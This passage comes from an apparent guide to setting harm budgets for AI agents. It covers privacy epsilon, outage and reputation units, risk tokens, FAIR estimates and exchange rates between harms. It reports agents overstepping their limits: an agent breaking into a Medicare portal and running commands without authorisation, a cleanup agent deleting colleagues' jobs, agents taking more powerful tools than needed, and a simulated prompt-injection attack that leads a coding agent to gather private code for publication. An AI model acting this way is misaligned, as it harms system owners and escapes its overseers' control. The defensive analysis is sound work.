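Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O]

If ε is 0, any answer is as likely with the person in the data as without them, so it reveals nothing about them. If ε is 0.1, any answer is at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely with the person in the data as without them.

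Suppose an agent in a personnel department answers questions about a staff health survey, such as how many employees have diabetes. One person's data can change that count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, at a scale of 1/ε. The answer is off by an average of 10 people when ε is 0.1 and one person when ε is 1.

The losses from successive queries add up. Ten queries at 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, so a ledger with a limit of 1 would allow ten such queries and refuse the eleventh. Suppose a snoop starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a colleague took part in the survey. One answer can raise that to at most 52.5%, ten answers to at most 73%, and 50 answers (a total ε of 5) to at most 99.3%.

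The simple sum is an upper limit on the loss. More refined methods give a lower total for long series of queries, but they usually add a small probability that the guarantee fails.

Epsilon is the only unit for disclosure that comes with a theorem about how it adds up, but it applies to very few of the things agents do. If an agent emails somebody's record word for word, the message is certain when the record is in the data and impossible when it isn't, so no finite ε satisfies the formula. A language model's summary of a mailbox has no known ε unless the system was designed to provide one. Epsilon is practical mainly when an agent can reach a database only through software that adds the noise.

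Epsilon does not cover secrets about an organisation either. Near and colleagues describe a privacy-preserving analysis as one that reveals useful information about the population. A firm's total sales are that kind of information, and a competitor could learn them almost exactly at a low epsilon. Epsilon also ignores how sensitive the information is and who receives it, so a question about shoe sizes can use as much of the budget as one about HIV status.

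Refilling an epsilon budget needs particular care because the privacy loss from earlier answers remains. A limit of 1 a month on the same survey allows a total of 12 over a year. How large the total should be is a policy choice, which the US Census Bureau has had to make for its published statistics.

### Outages

Outages can be measured in four obvious units: minutes of downtime, user-minutes (minutes multiplied by the users affected), failed requests and lost revenue. These units can rank the same incidents differently. Suppose a web shop has 150 users online at 3 a.m. and 9,000 at noon. Each user makes two requests a minute and spends an average of 5 cents a minute. An agent causes three faults on different days. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes no customer returns to buy later.

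| Fault | Minutes down | User-minutes | Failed requests | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down for 20 minutes at 3 a.m. | 20 | 3,000 | 6,000 | $150 |
| Down for 6 minutes at noon | 6 | 54,000 | 108,000 | $2,700 |
| 2% of requests fail for 4 busy hours | 0 | 0 | 86,400 | $2,160 |

The night-time fault ranks worst when measured in minutes, although it did the least damage. Measuring in user-minutes corrects that but leaves out the third fault, because the site never went down. Counting failed requests covers all three faults, but it gives a failed product photo the same weight as a failed payment. Programs that retry automatically can also multiply the count without affecting any more customers.

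The electricity industry has a similar problem and measures outages by both their duration and the number of customers affected. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* defines a major outage as one that affects 30,000 customers or 15% of a county's customers, whichever is less. The average major outage lengthened from 9.6 to 11.8 hours between 2018 and 2024.

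*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators. The survey asked respondents to estimate the total cost of a major outage, including opportunity and reputation costs. Of the 94 who did, 43% put the cost under $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% over $1 million. The sample is small, and the estimates were made from memory.

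Outage costs vary so widely that a standard price per hour is almost as doubtful as a price per record. Splunk's *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime*, based on a software vendor's survey of 2,000 executives at very large companies, puts the cost of downtime at over $900,000 an hour. At that rate, an outage would pass $100,000 in less than seven minutes. Uptime's respondents run a wider range of organisations, and many of their outages cost less than $100,000 in total.

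The harm from a large outage depends heavily on what stops working. According to Donnellan and colleagues, a ransomware attack halted online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days, with an estimated £300 million in lost sales, or about £6.5 million a day. A similar attack at Jaguar shut down manufacturing for five weeks, with estimated losses of £1.9 billion, or about £54 million a day. During a mainframe failure at Barclays bank, more than half of transactions failed. The share of failed transactions is more informative there than the length of the outage, because nearly half still went through.

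Uptime grades outages from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe), based on their combined effect on service, money, compliance, reputation and safety. The scale is easy to understand, but it doesn't work for a ledger because two category 2 outages do not add up to one category 4 outage.

None of the four units in the table counts lost work that no customer notices, either. When Malhotra's cleanup agent deleted its colleagues' training jobs, no website went down, so the charge in user-minutes would have been zero. Donnellan and colleagues make the same point about data centres used for AI training, where a power or cooling failure can waste expensive work even if customers are unaffected. For an agent on a computing cluster, a better unit is the hours of computing that somebody would have to repeat.

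### Reputation

Reputational harm is the hardest of the four to measure. The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. This definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A bank that bases its agents' charges on its own operational loss records may therefore charge nothing for reputational harm.

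Messages sent outside the organisation are the easiest thing to count, and software can count them before they go out. Recipients are a better unit than messages, because one newsletter may reach 50,000 people. The number of recipients is still only a rough measure of harm, since most messages do none and the most harmful one may go to a single journalist.

Complaints are closer to the harm, but they arrive days later and many unhappy customers never complain. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so an agent will seem to improve if the firm hides its contact form. Losing customers matters more to the business, but it takes longer to show up, and customers leave for many other reasons. To isolate the agent's effect, the firm would have to compare customers who dealt with the agent with similar customers who didn't.

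#### Event studies

Economists who want a dollar figure for reputation usually turn to share prices. An event study estimates how much of a price change was due to a particular piece of news. The researcher first uses earlier trading days to work out how the share normally moves with the market, then predicts its return on the day of the news and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

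AR = R − (α + β × R_m)

Here R is the share's return, R_m is the market's return, β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion announces that a failed system has cost it $50 million. Its shares fall 3% that day while the market falls 1%, and the company has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, or −$180 million. The announced loss explains $50 million of this. Researchers often attribute the other $130 million to reputation, but that is an interpretation, since investors may also have concluded that the firm is badly run and will have more failures, or that regulators will fine it.

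*The market value impact of operational loss events for US banks* (2006) covers 403 events at banks and 89 at insurers, which were all the publicly reported events from 1978 to 2003 that cost a publicly traded American institution at least $10 million. Share prices fell significantly, and the companies lost significantly more in market value than the amount of the operational loss. The average reaction was larger for insurers than for banks, and firms with strong growth prospects lost proportionately more.

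The results for cyber attacks are less consistent. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) reviews the literature. Early research found falls of 2.7% within a day and 4.7% over three days. Some later work found losses of 15% to 18% over the following year, but other researchers found no significant effect, and a few found gains.

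Mutallimov and colleagues looked at company accounts instead. They matched 338 incidents at listed American firms with similar firms that had not been attacked, and followed both groups for four quarters before and after the incident. Data breaches raised liabilities by about 13% by the third quarter afterwards, with no lasting fall in operating income. Ransomware left liabilities about the same but reduced operating income in the third and fourth quarters. Mixing the two types may explain some of the earlier disagreement. The accounts still don't isolate reputational harm, because repairs and interrupted business affect them too.

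Event studies are of little direct use in setting an agent's budget. They cover incidents large enough to make the news, while an agent's typical mistake is a wrong answer to one customer. If that answer costs the $10 billion company $20,000 of goodwill, its market value falls by 0.0002%, which is far too small to detect among ordinary price movements. The studies do support including reputational harm in the budget when an agent could cause a large public failure.

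A firm could also charge for reputation twice. IBM's average breach cost includes lost business, and Uptime's respondents included reputation in their outage costs. A firm that uses either figure as a charge should not add a separate reputation charge for the same incident.

### Tests for a usable unit

A ledger's unit must pass four tests. Someone must be able to estimate the charge before the action, or the rule S + c ≤ L can't stop anything. Someone must be able to check the charge afterwards, or mistakes in the estimates will persist. Charges must add up, so that two small harms together count about the same as one harm of their combined size. And the person who sets the limit must understand what a given number allows. The table applies these tests to the main candidates.

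| Unit | Known before the action | Checked afterwards | Adds up | Understood by the person setting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Yes | Yes, from bank records | Yes | Yes |
| Net loss | Only as an estimate | Yes, after recoveries | Yes | Yes |
| Records exposed | Usually | Yes, from logs | Yes, apart from repeats | Yes |
| Weighted records | Usually | The count, but not the weights | Yes | Only with examples |
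| Dollars from a flat cost per record | Yes | Yes, and often far off | Poorly | Looks clearer than it is |
| Epsilon | Yes, where software adds the noise | By examining the software | Yes, as an upper limit | Rarely |
| User-minutes | Only as an estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed requests | Only as an estimate | Yes | Yes, apart from retries | Yes |
| Outside recipients | Yes, except for public posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
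| Abnormal share return | No | Only for large events | Poorly | Yes |

Payments do best on these tests, and outside recipients do nearly as well, but neither measures harm directly. The tests show whether a ledger can work with a unit, and a unit can pass all of them without counting the damage an agent causes. The units closest to harm, such as net loss, tend to fail the first test.

A second unit can correct the first, just as realised losses can correct estimated charges. A firm could charge its support agent for each outside recipient and review complaints every month. It could charge an agent that restarts services for the expected user-minutes, based on the usual traffic at that hour and the usual length of a restart. The monitoring system would then supply the actual figure within minutes.

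Other checks take much longer. Mutallimov and colleagues cite an average of 184 days between the discovery of an operational incident and its appearance in a firm's books. An agent's daily budget would refill about 180 times before the accounts showed that its charges were too low.

Translating a proposed limit into incidents before anyone approves it helps with the last test. "54,000 user-minutes a month" means little to most managers, but they can judge whether they would accept one six-minute outage at noon with 9,000 customers online. For epsilon, the equivalent is the snoop's confidence rising from 50% to 73%. If the manager can't say whether that is acceptable, approval should wait until somebody can.

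## Convert different harms into one currency

A firm needs a common currency to set a single limit on different kinds of harm. Suppose a web shop instead gives its agent separate weekly limits of $5,000 of wrong refunds, 100 disclosed customer records and 20,000 user-minutes of outage, and regards each of these as about as bad as losing $5,000. The agent could reach all three limits in the same week and do about $15,000 of harm. If the shop will accept only $5,000 in total, then with separate limits it has to cut each one to a third. The agent must then stop after 33 disclosed records, even in a week with no outages or wrong refunds. A single $5,000 limit on total harm would let the agent continue in such a week.

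A currency also lets the agent compare different ways of doing a job. Say the shop's checkout is stuck. The agent can restart the payment service, which would make customers lose 4,000 user-minutes, or it can send the software's supplier a log containing 15 customers' records. Those two numbers don't show which option does less harm. At invented exchange rates of $0.25 a user-minute and $50 a record, the restart costs $1,000 and sending the log costs $750.

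The general formula for the charge is a weighted sum:

c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each h is the amount of one kind of harm, and each w is the exchange rate for that harm. The result is the c in the rule S + c ≤ L.

The formula assumes that exchange rates are constant, so the thousandth leaked record counts as much as the first. In real breaches, a leak of ten times as many records costs only about twice as much. The formula also assumes that how much one harm counts doesn't depend on the others. But a leak of passwords during an outage, when customers can't log in to change them, may be worse than the leak and the outage on separate days. This assumption differs from statistical independence, which isn't required for adding expected losses. The formula also lets the agent do more of one harm by doing less of another, which some people reject for the gravest harms.

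The currency can be a risk unit that the organisation defines for itself, an estimate in money, or a severity score.

### Risk tokens and lines of credit

The JASON group, which advises the American government on science and national security, proposed risk tokens in 2004 to help intelligence agencies share more documents. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. As Parkinson and colleagues describe the proposal, employees would get new tokens every year and ask a manager for more if they needed them.

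The token is clearly defined but has no exchange rates. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that the JASON report gives no mathematical model for calculating the risk of an access or the value of a token. Nobody could use the report to calculate how many tokens to charge for a week with a printed copy.

Cheng and colleagues, at IBM and the US Department of Defense, model risk as the value of the information multiplied by the probability of unauthorised disclosure. In their sample settings, damage increases tenfold with each level of sensitivity. The probability depends on how tempting the document is to a person with a given clearance, and on how likely that person is to reveal information by accident. For someone cleared to level 5, the temptation part alone gives a 5.6% chance of leaking a level 5 document and a 26.9% chance of leaking a level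 6 document. Since the damage is also ten times greater, the level 6 document carries about 48 times the risk.

These probabilities can't be real leak rates, since even the most trusted reader of the least sensitive document is assigned a 4.7% chance of leaking it. Cheng and colleagues call them guesses, and argue that every access rule contains such a guess, though usually not an explicit one.

If the risk rating is below a soft boundary, the system allows the access without using any of the user's risk credit. If the rating is above a hard boundary, the system refuses. In between, it deducts the difference between the rating and the soft boundary from the user's line of risk credit. Suppose the soft boundary is 10, the hard boundary is 50 and the user has a credit of 60.

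| Request | Rated risk | Charge | Credit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First document | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Second document | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Third document | 35 | 25 | Refused, 10 left |
| Less sensitive document | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With this way of charging, the organisation's total risk can exceed the sum of all the lines of credit, although Cheng and colleagues say it always stays below that sum. The first two documents carry a total risk of 70, which already exceeds the credit of 60, and the user can keep reading documents rated 10 forever without using any credit.

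Their own prototype, for an IBM data-analysis system called System S, avoids the problem by deducting the full risk. The credit of 60 then covers one document rated 35 and leaves 25. This matters more for agents than for people, because an agent can make thousands of low-rated requests in a day. A ledger for agents should deduct the full risk, or at least keep a separate count of the free requests.

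### A market in risk

With a line of credit, someone still has to decide how much each employee gets. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) propose letting employees buy and sell tokens that each stand for a fixed amount of expected harm. Security officers limit the number of tokens to match the total harm the organisation can tolerate. Employees bid in an internal currency, so the tokens should go to those who expect the most benefit from using them. Bonuses tied to trading profits give employees a reason to bid honestly.

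Molloy and colleagues tested the idea in simulations and found that a market gave a better balance of benefit and risk than handing out tokens in advance. They also compared the market with the Bell–LaPadula model, the classic military rule that people may read documents only up to their own clearance. That model produced more benefit than the market but much more harm, and it was more likely to end in a net loss. The researchers chose the benefits, damages and risks themselves because they had no real data on losses from leaks. The simulated traders' risk estimates were also never far from the truth, which a real organisation can't count on.

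They discuss the objection that nobody can measure these risks well, and reply that the cap holds even if the measurements are inaccurate. The cap does still limit the number of tokens used, but the actual harm can be higher than that limit implies if the risks are assigned the wrong number of tokens.

The market price of a token shows how badly employees want to take risks, but it can't supply the exchange rates in the weighted sum. Someone still has to decide how many tokens a leaked medical record or an hour's outage is worth.

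### Prices for permissions

In *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013) put prices on the permissions that come with a job role. They use a currency specific to the organisation, partly because some harms, such as a hospital's failure to provide care, may have no dollar value.

The unit count starts from the most damage that misuse could do. In the hospital example, a privacy breach counts as 2 units per record, so a query that returns up to 10 records uses 20 units, and one that returns a table of 100 uses 200. Unlike the risk in Fuzzy MLS, this figure doesn't account for how likely the misuse is. A token from one scheme therefore can't be compared with a unit from the other, even if both organisations fear the same leak.

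A surcharge encourages people to use their least powerful role. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

price = task cost + (role weight ÷ task cost) − 1

where the role weight is the sum of the costs of all the tasks in the role. In one example, an intern with a weekly budget of 200 wants to do a task with a cost of 5, which belongs to a role the intern doesn't hold. The role has a weight of 15, so the ordinary price is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. People outside the role pay five times as much, or 35. The intern could do this five times in a week, but would have only 25 left for normal work. Where two roles must stay in different hands, the multiplier is infinite.

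The surcharge can misprice tasks in powerful roles. If a role has a weight of 1,000, a task with a cost of 1 has a price of 1 + 1,000 − 1 = 1,000, while one with a cost of 100 has a price of 100 + 10 − 1 = 109. The less harmful task's price is about nine times as high. An organisation that borrows the idea would do better to use a percentage surcharge for powerful roles.

#### Elastic least privilege

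Parkinson and colleagues adapt these ideas to agents in a scheme called elastic least privilege, which scores each minute that an agent holds extra access. A minute scores 1 for permission to read, 3 for permission to write, and 9 for permission to change settings or other people's access. The scores are meant to rank the options and make more powerful access harder to get, and the researchers say they are not estimates of loss.

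A multiplier then increases the amount deducted from the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions. The main forbidden combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or send them out, all in the same session. If an agent has one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third no matter how much budget remains. Unlike in a plain weighted sum, the deduction for one permission therefore depends on what else the agent has held.

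In their worked example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. It has been reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because the code is public and changing it sends something out. An agent that takes both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. If it instead reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes and gives up both, it uses 93 units. That total includes a small increase for repeated requests, which raises the rate for reading and writing from 12 to 14 units a minute.

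The other half of the example is an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository every minute, and the surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate from 3.5 to 49.3 a minute. The agent gets eight repositories, but the budget doesn't cover a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the system withdraws all eight. By then the agent has held each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy a great deal of code. The agent also asks twice for a way to publish, and the system refuses both times because of the rule against the forbidden combination, not because of the budget.

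The budget limits how much access the agent can hold. If it starts full, the agent gets at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour, enough to hold five write permissions for the whole hour if no multiplier applies. The budget caps total access for any positive weights, but changing them from 1, 3 and 9 to 1, 10 and 100 would allow far fewer minutes of write access and send tasks back to the owner for approval more often. All of this comes from an illustrative simulation, and Parkinson and colleagues leave the right weights as an open question.

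### Why these currencies saw little use

Du and colleagues say that most work on risk-based access control never got much beyond concepts and designs. They suggest that ordinary permissions may have been good enough for people, because most employees act in good faith, the rest have reason to fear an audit, and nobody can do much in a minute.

Ordinary permissions didn't work well everywhere, though. Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of all accesses to patient records went through an emergency override. In one month, staff used the override on 54% of active records. There were too many exceptions to check for misuse. Priced exceptions might have helped these hospitals, so something about the schemes themselves probably also explains why they weren't adopted.

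Parkinson and colleagues describe several obstacles that earlier researchers had raised. People would have to think about a budget every time they opened a file. Someone would have to decide how much of the budget each task would use. The schemes also relied on self-interest, and employees might spend whatever they had left just before a reset.

Agents remove the first obstacle, because software can label every option with the amount it would use from the budget, and an agent can read those labels without getting tired. Agents also make the second obstacle a little easier to overcome. Parkinson and colleagues suggest setting amounts for broad classes of operation, such as reading and writing, which large platforms already define. Agents add another reason to have a budget, because they act at machine speed and audits don't deter them.

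An AI agent has no bonus to earn and no intrinsic reason to save its budget, so the incentives in Molloy and colleagues' market don't carry over without a substitute. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. They leave open whether visible prices would change that, and they warn that a hijacked agent could use those prices to find the most sensitive data.

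The remaining difficulty is choosing the exchange rates. An agent can quickly read a list of rates for 10,000 harms, but someone still has to decide whether a leaked address should count for more or less than a minute of downtime.

### Estimated money

Estimating harm in money has an advantage over using an invented token, because a firm can compare the estimate with what it later pays. The best-known method for putting security risks into money is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Jones developed. FAIR breaks a risk down into how often a loss event happens and how much each event costs. Analysts then estimate the cost separately in six categories, which makes them less likely to forget one.

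Suppose an agent that emails customers has a 20% chance each month of sending somebody the wrong file. All the figures here are invented.

| Category of loss | Example for a misdirected file | Loss if it happens | Chance after a misdirected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Staff or systems stop working | $0 | – |
| Response | Staff investigate and notify the customer | $2,000 | 100% |
| Replacement | The firm replaces damaged equipment | $0 | – |
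| Fines and judgments | A regulator imposes a penalty | $50,000 | 10% |
| Competitive advantage | A rival learns a trade secret | $0 | – |
| Reputation | Customers leave | $20,000 | 25% |

A simulation plays out the month many times. In each run, the computer first draws whether a file goes astray. If one does, it draws whether there is a fine and whether customers leave, then adds up the losses. A real analysis would usually also draw the size of each loss from a range. The table shows what 10,000 runs would give on average, once with the fine and the departures drawn independently, and once assuming that customers always leave if there is a fine.

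| Loss in the month | Runs with independent draws | Runs if a fine always drives customers away |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| $2,000 | 1,350 | 1,500 |
| $22,000 | 450 | 300 |
| $52,000 | 150 | 0 |
| $72,000 | 50 | 200 |

The average loss is $2,400 a month whether the losses are independent or occur together. If the agent sends 400 emails a month, the firm could charge it $6 per email. The 99th percentile is $52,000 if the losses are independent and $72,000 if they occur together, so a firm that bases its charges on bad cases also has to know which losses tend to occur together.

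FAIR measures only the organisation's own losses. If the budget should also cover harm to customers, the table needs a seventh line.

The method also can't be more accurate than its inputs, and running 10,000 simulations doesn't fix a bad estimate. But writing the estimates down lets people challenge them one at a time. For example, a colleague who knows that the regulator has never fined anyone for a single misdirected file can object to the 10%, but would find it much harder to object to a token price of 7.

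### Severity scores

A severity score is quicker to produce because nobody has to estimate a loss in money. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a framework in which a language model scores an agent's action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and people can review the scores. The framework multiplies each score by its dimension's weight, adds the results and rescales the total to between 0 and 100. Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 to 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

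This is also a weighted sum, but the rescaling makes it an average. Suppose there are five dimensions with equal weights, and an action gets the worst possible score of 1 on privacy and 0.1 on each of the other four. The total is 100 × (1 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 28, and the system approves the action. Adding more dimensions on which the action is harmless would lower the score further.

Satta Chiris and Mishra include a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which would flag this case. The action has a concentration of 72 on their scale of 0 to 100, and they recommend a targeted review when a low score hides one or two serious problems. The thresholds alone wouldn't trigger that review. Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest possible weights of 50% for universal dimensions, 40% for field-specific ones and 10% for risks specific to the action. The dangers peculiar to deleting a live database could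 then add at most 10 points out of 100.

AURA scores each action separately, so a ledger would have to add up the scores over a week. Adding scores can understate large harms, which is easier to see on a scale with fixed levels. The UK government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that the country might face, grades impact from 1 to 5. In the 2023 edition, level 1 covered economic costs in the millions of pounds and level 5 covered tens of billions. Ten level 1 events costing £5 million each would score 10 in total, while one level 5 event costing £20 billion would score only 5, despite doing 400 times as much damage as the ten smaller events combined.

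Like the Uptime Institute's outage grades, the numbers on such a scale are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. The register reasonably uses its levels to compare emergencies, but a budget can use levels only after someone converts each into an amount, such as £5 million for level 1.

Combining likelihood with severity causes further errors. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that the coloured grids many organisations use for this can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also showed that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

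A grid with two levels on each side is enough to show this. Suppose a mistake counts as likely if its chance is above 50% and as severe if it would cost more than $50,000. A mistake is low risk if it is neither, medium risk if it is only one of these, and high risk if it is both.

| Mistake | Chance | Damage | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overwrites a price list | 45% | $45,000 | Low | $20,250 |
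| Agent sends duplicate orders | 60% | $15,000 | Medium | $9,000 |

The medium risk has less than half the expected loss of the low one. Cox found that grids do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, and that in such cases they can be worse than choosing at random. Many of an agent's mistakes probably follow that pattern. Finer levels reduce the errors but don't remove them, because each level still covers a range of values.

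Severity scores are still useful for a first sort, such as deciding which actions need a proper estimate, but they shouldn't be the currency of a ledger.

### Where the exchange rates come from

Some exchange rates can come from records, such as the average sales lost per user-minute. The others have to come from people's judgement. Asking a manager whether privacy is more important than uptime is of little use, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. A day without sales is more important than one leaked address but less important than a million leaked medical files.

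In swing weighting, a standard technique in decision analysis, the manager compares specific amounts of each harm. The manager considers the range of each harm, from best case to worst, and imagines that every harm is at its worst. The manager then gives 100 points to the change from worst to best that would bring the most relief, and gives the other changes points in proportion to the relief they would bring.

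Suppose the manager of the web shop considers a quarter in which the agent might disclose up to 1,000 records, pay up to $20,000 in wrong refunds and cause up to 50,000 user-minutes of outage. The manager cares most about avoiding the disclosures and gives that 100 points, then gives 40 to avoiding the refunds and 25 to avoiding the outages. The refunds are already in dollars, so each point is worth $20,000 ÷ 40 = $500.

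| Change from worst to best | Points | Value | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records to none | 100 | $50,000 | $50 a record |
| $20,000 of wrong refunds to none | 40 | $20,000 | $1 a dollar |
| 50,000 user-minutes to none | 25 | $12,500 | $0.25 a user-minute |

At these rates, the log costs $750 and the restart $1,000, which is why the log was the better choice at the beginning of this section. That result depends on giving outages 25 points. With 15 points, a user-minute would cost $0.15 and the restart $600, so the agent should restart the service instead. The choice changes at 18.75 points, and few managers could say with confidence whether outages deserve 25 points or 18.

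Changing the points for refunds, by contrast, changes the charges for disclosures and outages by the same proportion. If the manager had given refunds 25 points instead of 40, a point would be worth $800, a record $80 and a user-minute $0.40. The log would still carry a smaller charge than the restart, at $1,200 against $1,600. But both charges would be 60% higher, and a $5,000 limit would cover 62 disclosed records instead of 100. An error in the refund points can therefore change how soon the agent has to stop without affecting any comparison between disclosures and outages.

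The ranges also affect the answer. If the worst case had been 2,000 records, the manager should have valued avoiding it about twice as much. People often adjust too little for a change in range, and if the manager gave the same points as before, the rate would fall to $25 a record. Asking again with a different range is an easy way to check whether the manager is responding to the amounts or only to the word "privacy".

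Finding the exchange rate at which a decision changes is often easier than agreeing on the correct rate. With outages valued at $0.25 a user-minute, sending the log is better as long as the harm per record is valued at less than $1,000 ÷ 15 ≈ $67. If everyone's figure for a record is between $20 and $60, the agent can send the log without them agreeing on the exact value. If their figures range from $20 to $200, the agent should ask a person which option to take, because the better option depends on whose figure it uses.

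## Decide where a dollar cap fails and harms need separate limits

A firm can give each kind of harm its own limit instead of agreeing on exchange rates between them. A hypothetical day for a customer support agent shows how much this choice matters. The agent issues 55 refunds of $40 each, for a total of $2,200. It then prepares an email whose attachment would expose 400 customer records to the wrong recipient. Finally, it proposes a configuration change, which the firm counts as 12 minutes of outage.

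| Rule for the day | 55 refunds | Email | Configuration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 cap on payments | First 50 pass, last 5 don't | Passes | Passes |
| $10,000 limit on converted harm, at $10 a record and $300 a minute | Pass | Passes | Passes |
| The same limit at $20 a record | Pass | Doesn't pass | Passes |
| Separate limits of $2,500, 50 records and 5 minutes | Pass | Doesn't pass | Doesn't pass |

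The payment cap blocks five refunds, which are probably the least harmful actions the agent attempts all day. The cap doesn't apply to the email or the configuration change because neither involves a payment.

The second rule counts refunds at face value and adds the other harms in dollars. The refunds count as $2,200, the email as $4,000 and the configuration change as $3,600, for a total of $9,800, which is under the limit. At $20 a record, the email would count as $8,000 and bring the total with the refunds to $10,200, so the agent would have to stop or ask. The configuration change would still fit, because the total without the email is $5,800.

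At a price between those two, such as $15 a record, the email passes but leaves no room for the configuration change. Prices between $10.50 and $19.50 block the outage but not the email, and prices above $19.50 block the email. The order of events also matters. If the agent had sent the email first thing in the morning, the email would have passed even at $20 a record, and the cap would have blocked the last five refunds and the configuration change instead.

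With separate limits, the rule from the first section applies once for each kind of harm, k:

S_k + c_k ≤ L_k for every k

When harms have separate limits, an action goes ahead only if it fits under all of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design allows for this. The charge is a single number when all the harm is financial, and a list of numbers when money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common unit.

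The table makes separate limits look slightly better than they should, because these ones are also much tighter. An agent that used up all three would do only $4,500 of harm at $10 a record and $300 a minute. A single $4,500 limit on converted harm would also have blocked the email and the configuration change. Separating the limits matters on a day with no refunds. The single limit would then allow the 400-record email, which counts as $4,000 of harm, while the 50-record limit would still block it. Under separate limits, an agent can't disclose more data just because it has issued fewer refunds that day.

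### What a dollar cap misses

A cap on running costs would have missed all three kinds of action. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits for each cycle, task and day, and has software outside the agent's control check them before every call. This is a good design for any ledger, but these limits count only token and tool charges.

Converting harm into dollars fixes the most obvious failure of a payment cap, which is that much harm involves no payment. Other problems remain.

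The first is harm to outsiders. A price of $10 a record usually reflects what the firm expects to pay, as in the FAIR method. One of the 400 customers may have moved to escape a violent partner. If he gets her new address, she may be in danger, but the firm's expected cost for her record is the same as for any other.

A dollar cap also fails for rare large losses. If a change to the firm's payment software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss, its expected loss is $500, about the same as a dozen refunds. The agent could make 20 such changes a day under the $10,000 limit, and over 250 working days the chance of at least one $50 million loss would be about 5%. A firm worth $20 million would not survive it. Charging each change at the 99.9th percentile of its loss would be worse, because that figure is zero and the cap would not limit these changes at all. Limiting the number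 of these changes, or having a person approve each one, works better.

Some legal duties also apply however much of the budget is left. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a firm to report a personal data breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Having $4,000 left in a budget doesn't make an unlawful disclosure lawful or remove the duty to report it. Chen uses similar reasoning to put commitments to outside parties in a separate class, whatever their price.

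A dollar cap also fails when prices are contested. Published costs per record differ by factors of hundreds, and in the example the outcome changes at $10.50 and again at $19.50. Nobody could use that evidence to show that the right price is $18 rather than $21, yet the number the firm has to choose determines whether 400 people's data goes out.

### Two cases in which no money moved

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body.

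OpenAI later told the agency responsible for Medicare that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted data.

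That finding comes from OpenAI, whose agent gained the unauthorised access, and Australia's investigation was still under way when Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) appeared in September. But the access is not in dispute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed it publicly, and the agency's security team confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

Neither a payment cap nor the support agent's three separate limits would have stopped this agent, because it paid nobody, exposed no customer records that anyone has found, and caused no reported outage. The incident still led to a government taskforce and a review by several agencies. The harm was the intrusion itself, which calls for a flat rule against running commands on a server without its owner's permission. That rule is harder to enforce than to write, because the agent went in through a public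 page, and a list of permitted websites might well have included the portal. Deducting the harm from the agent's budget afterwards would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident only by 12 August, nearly two months later.

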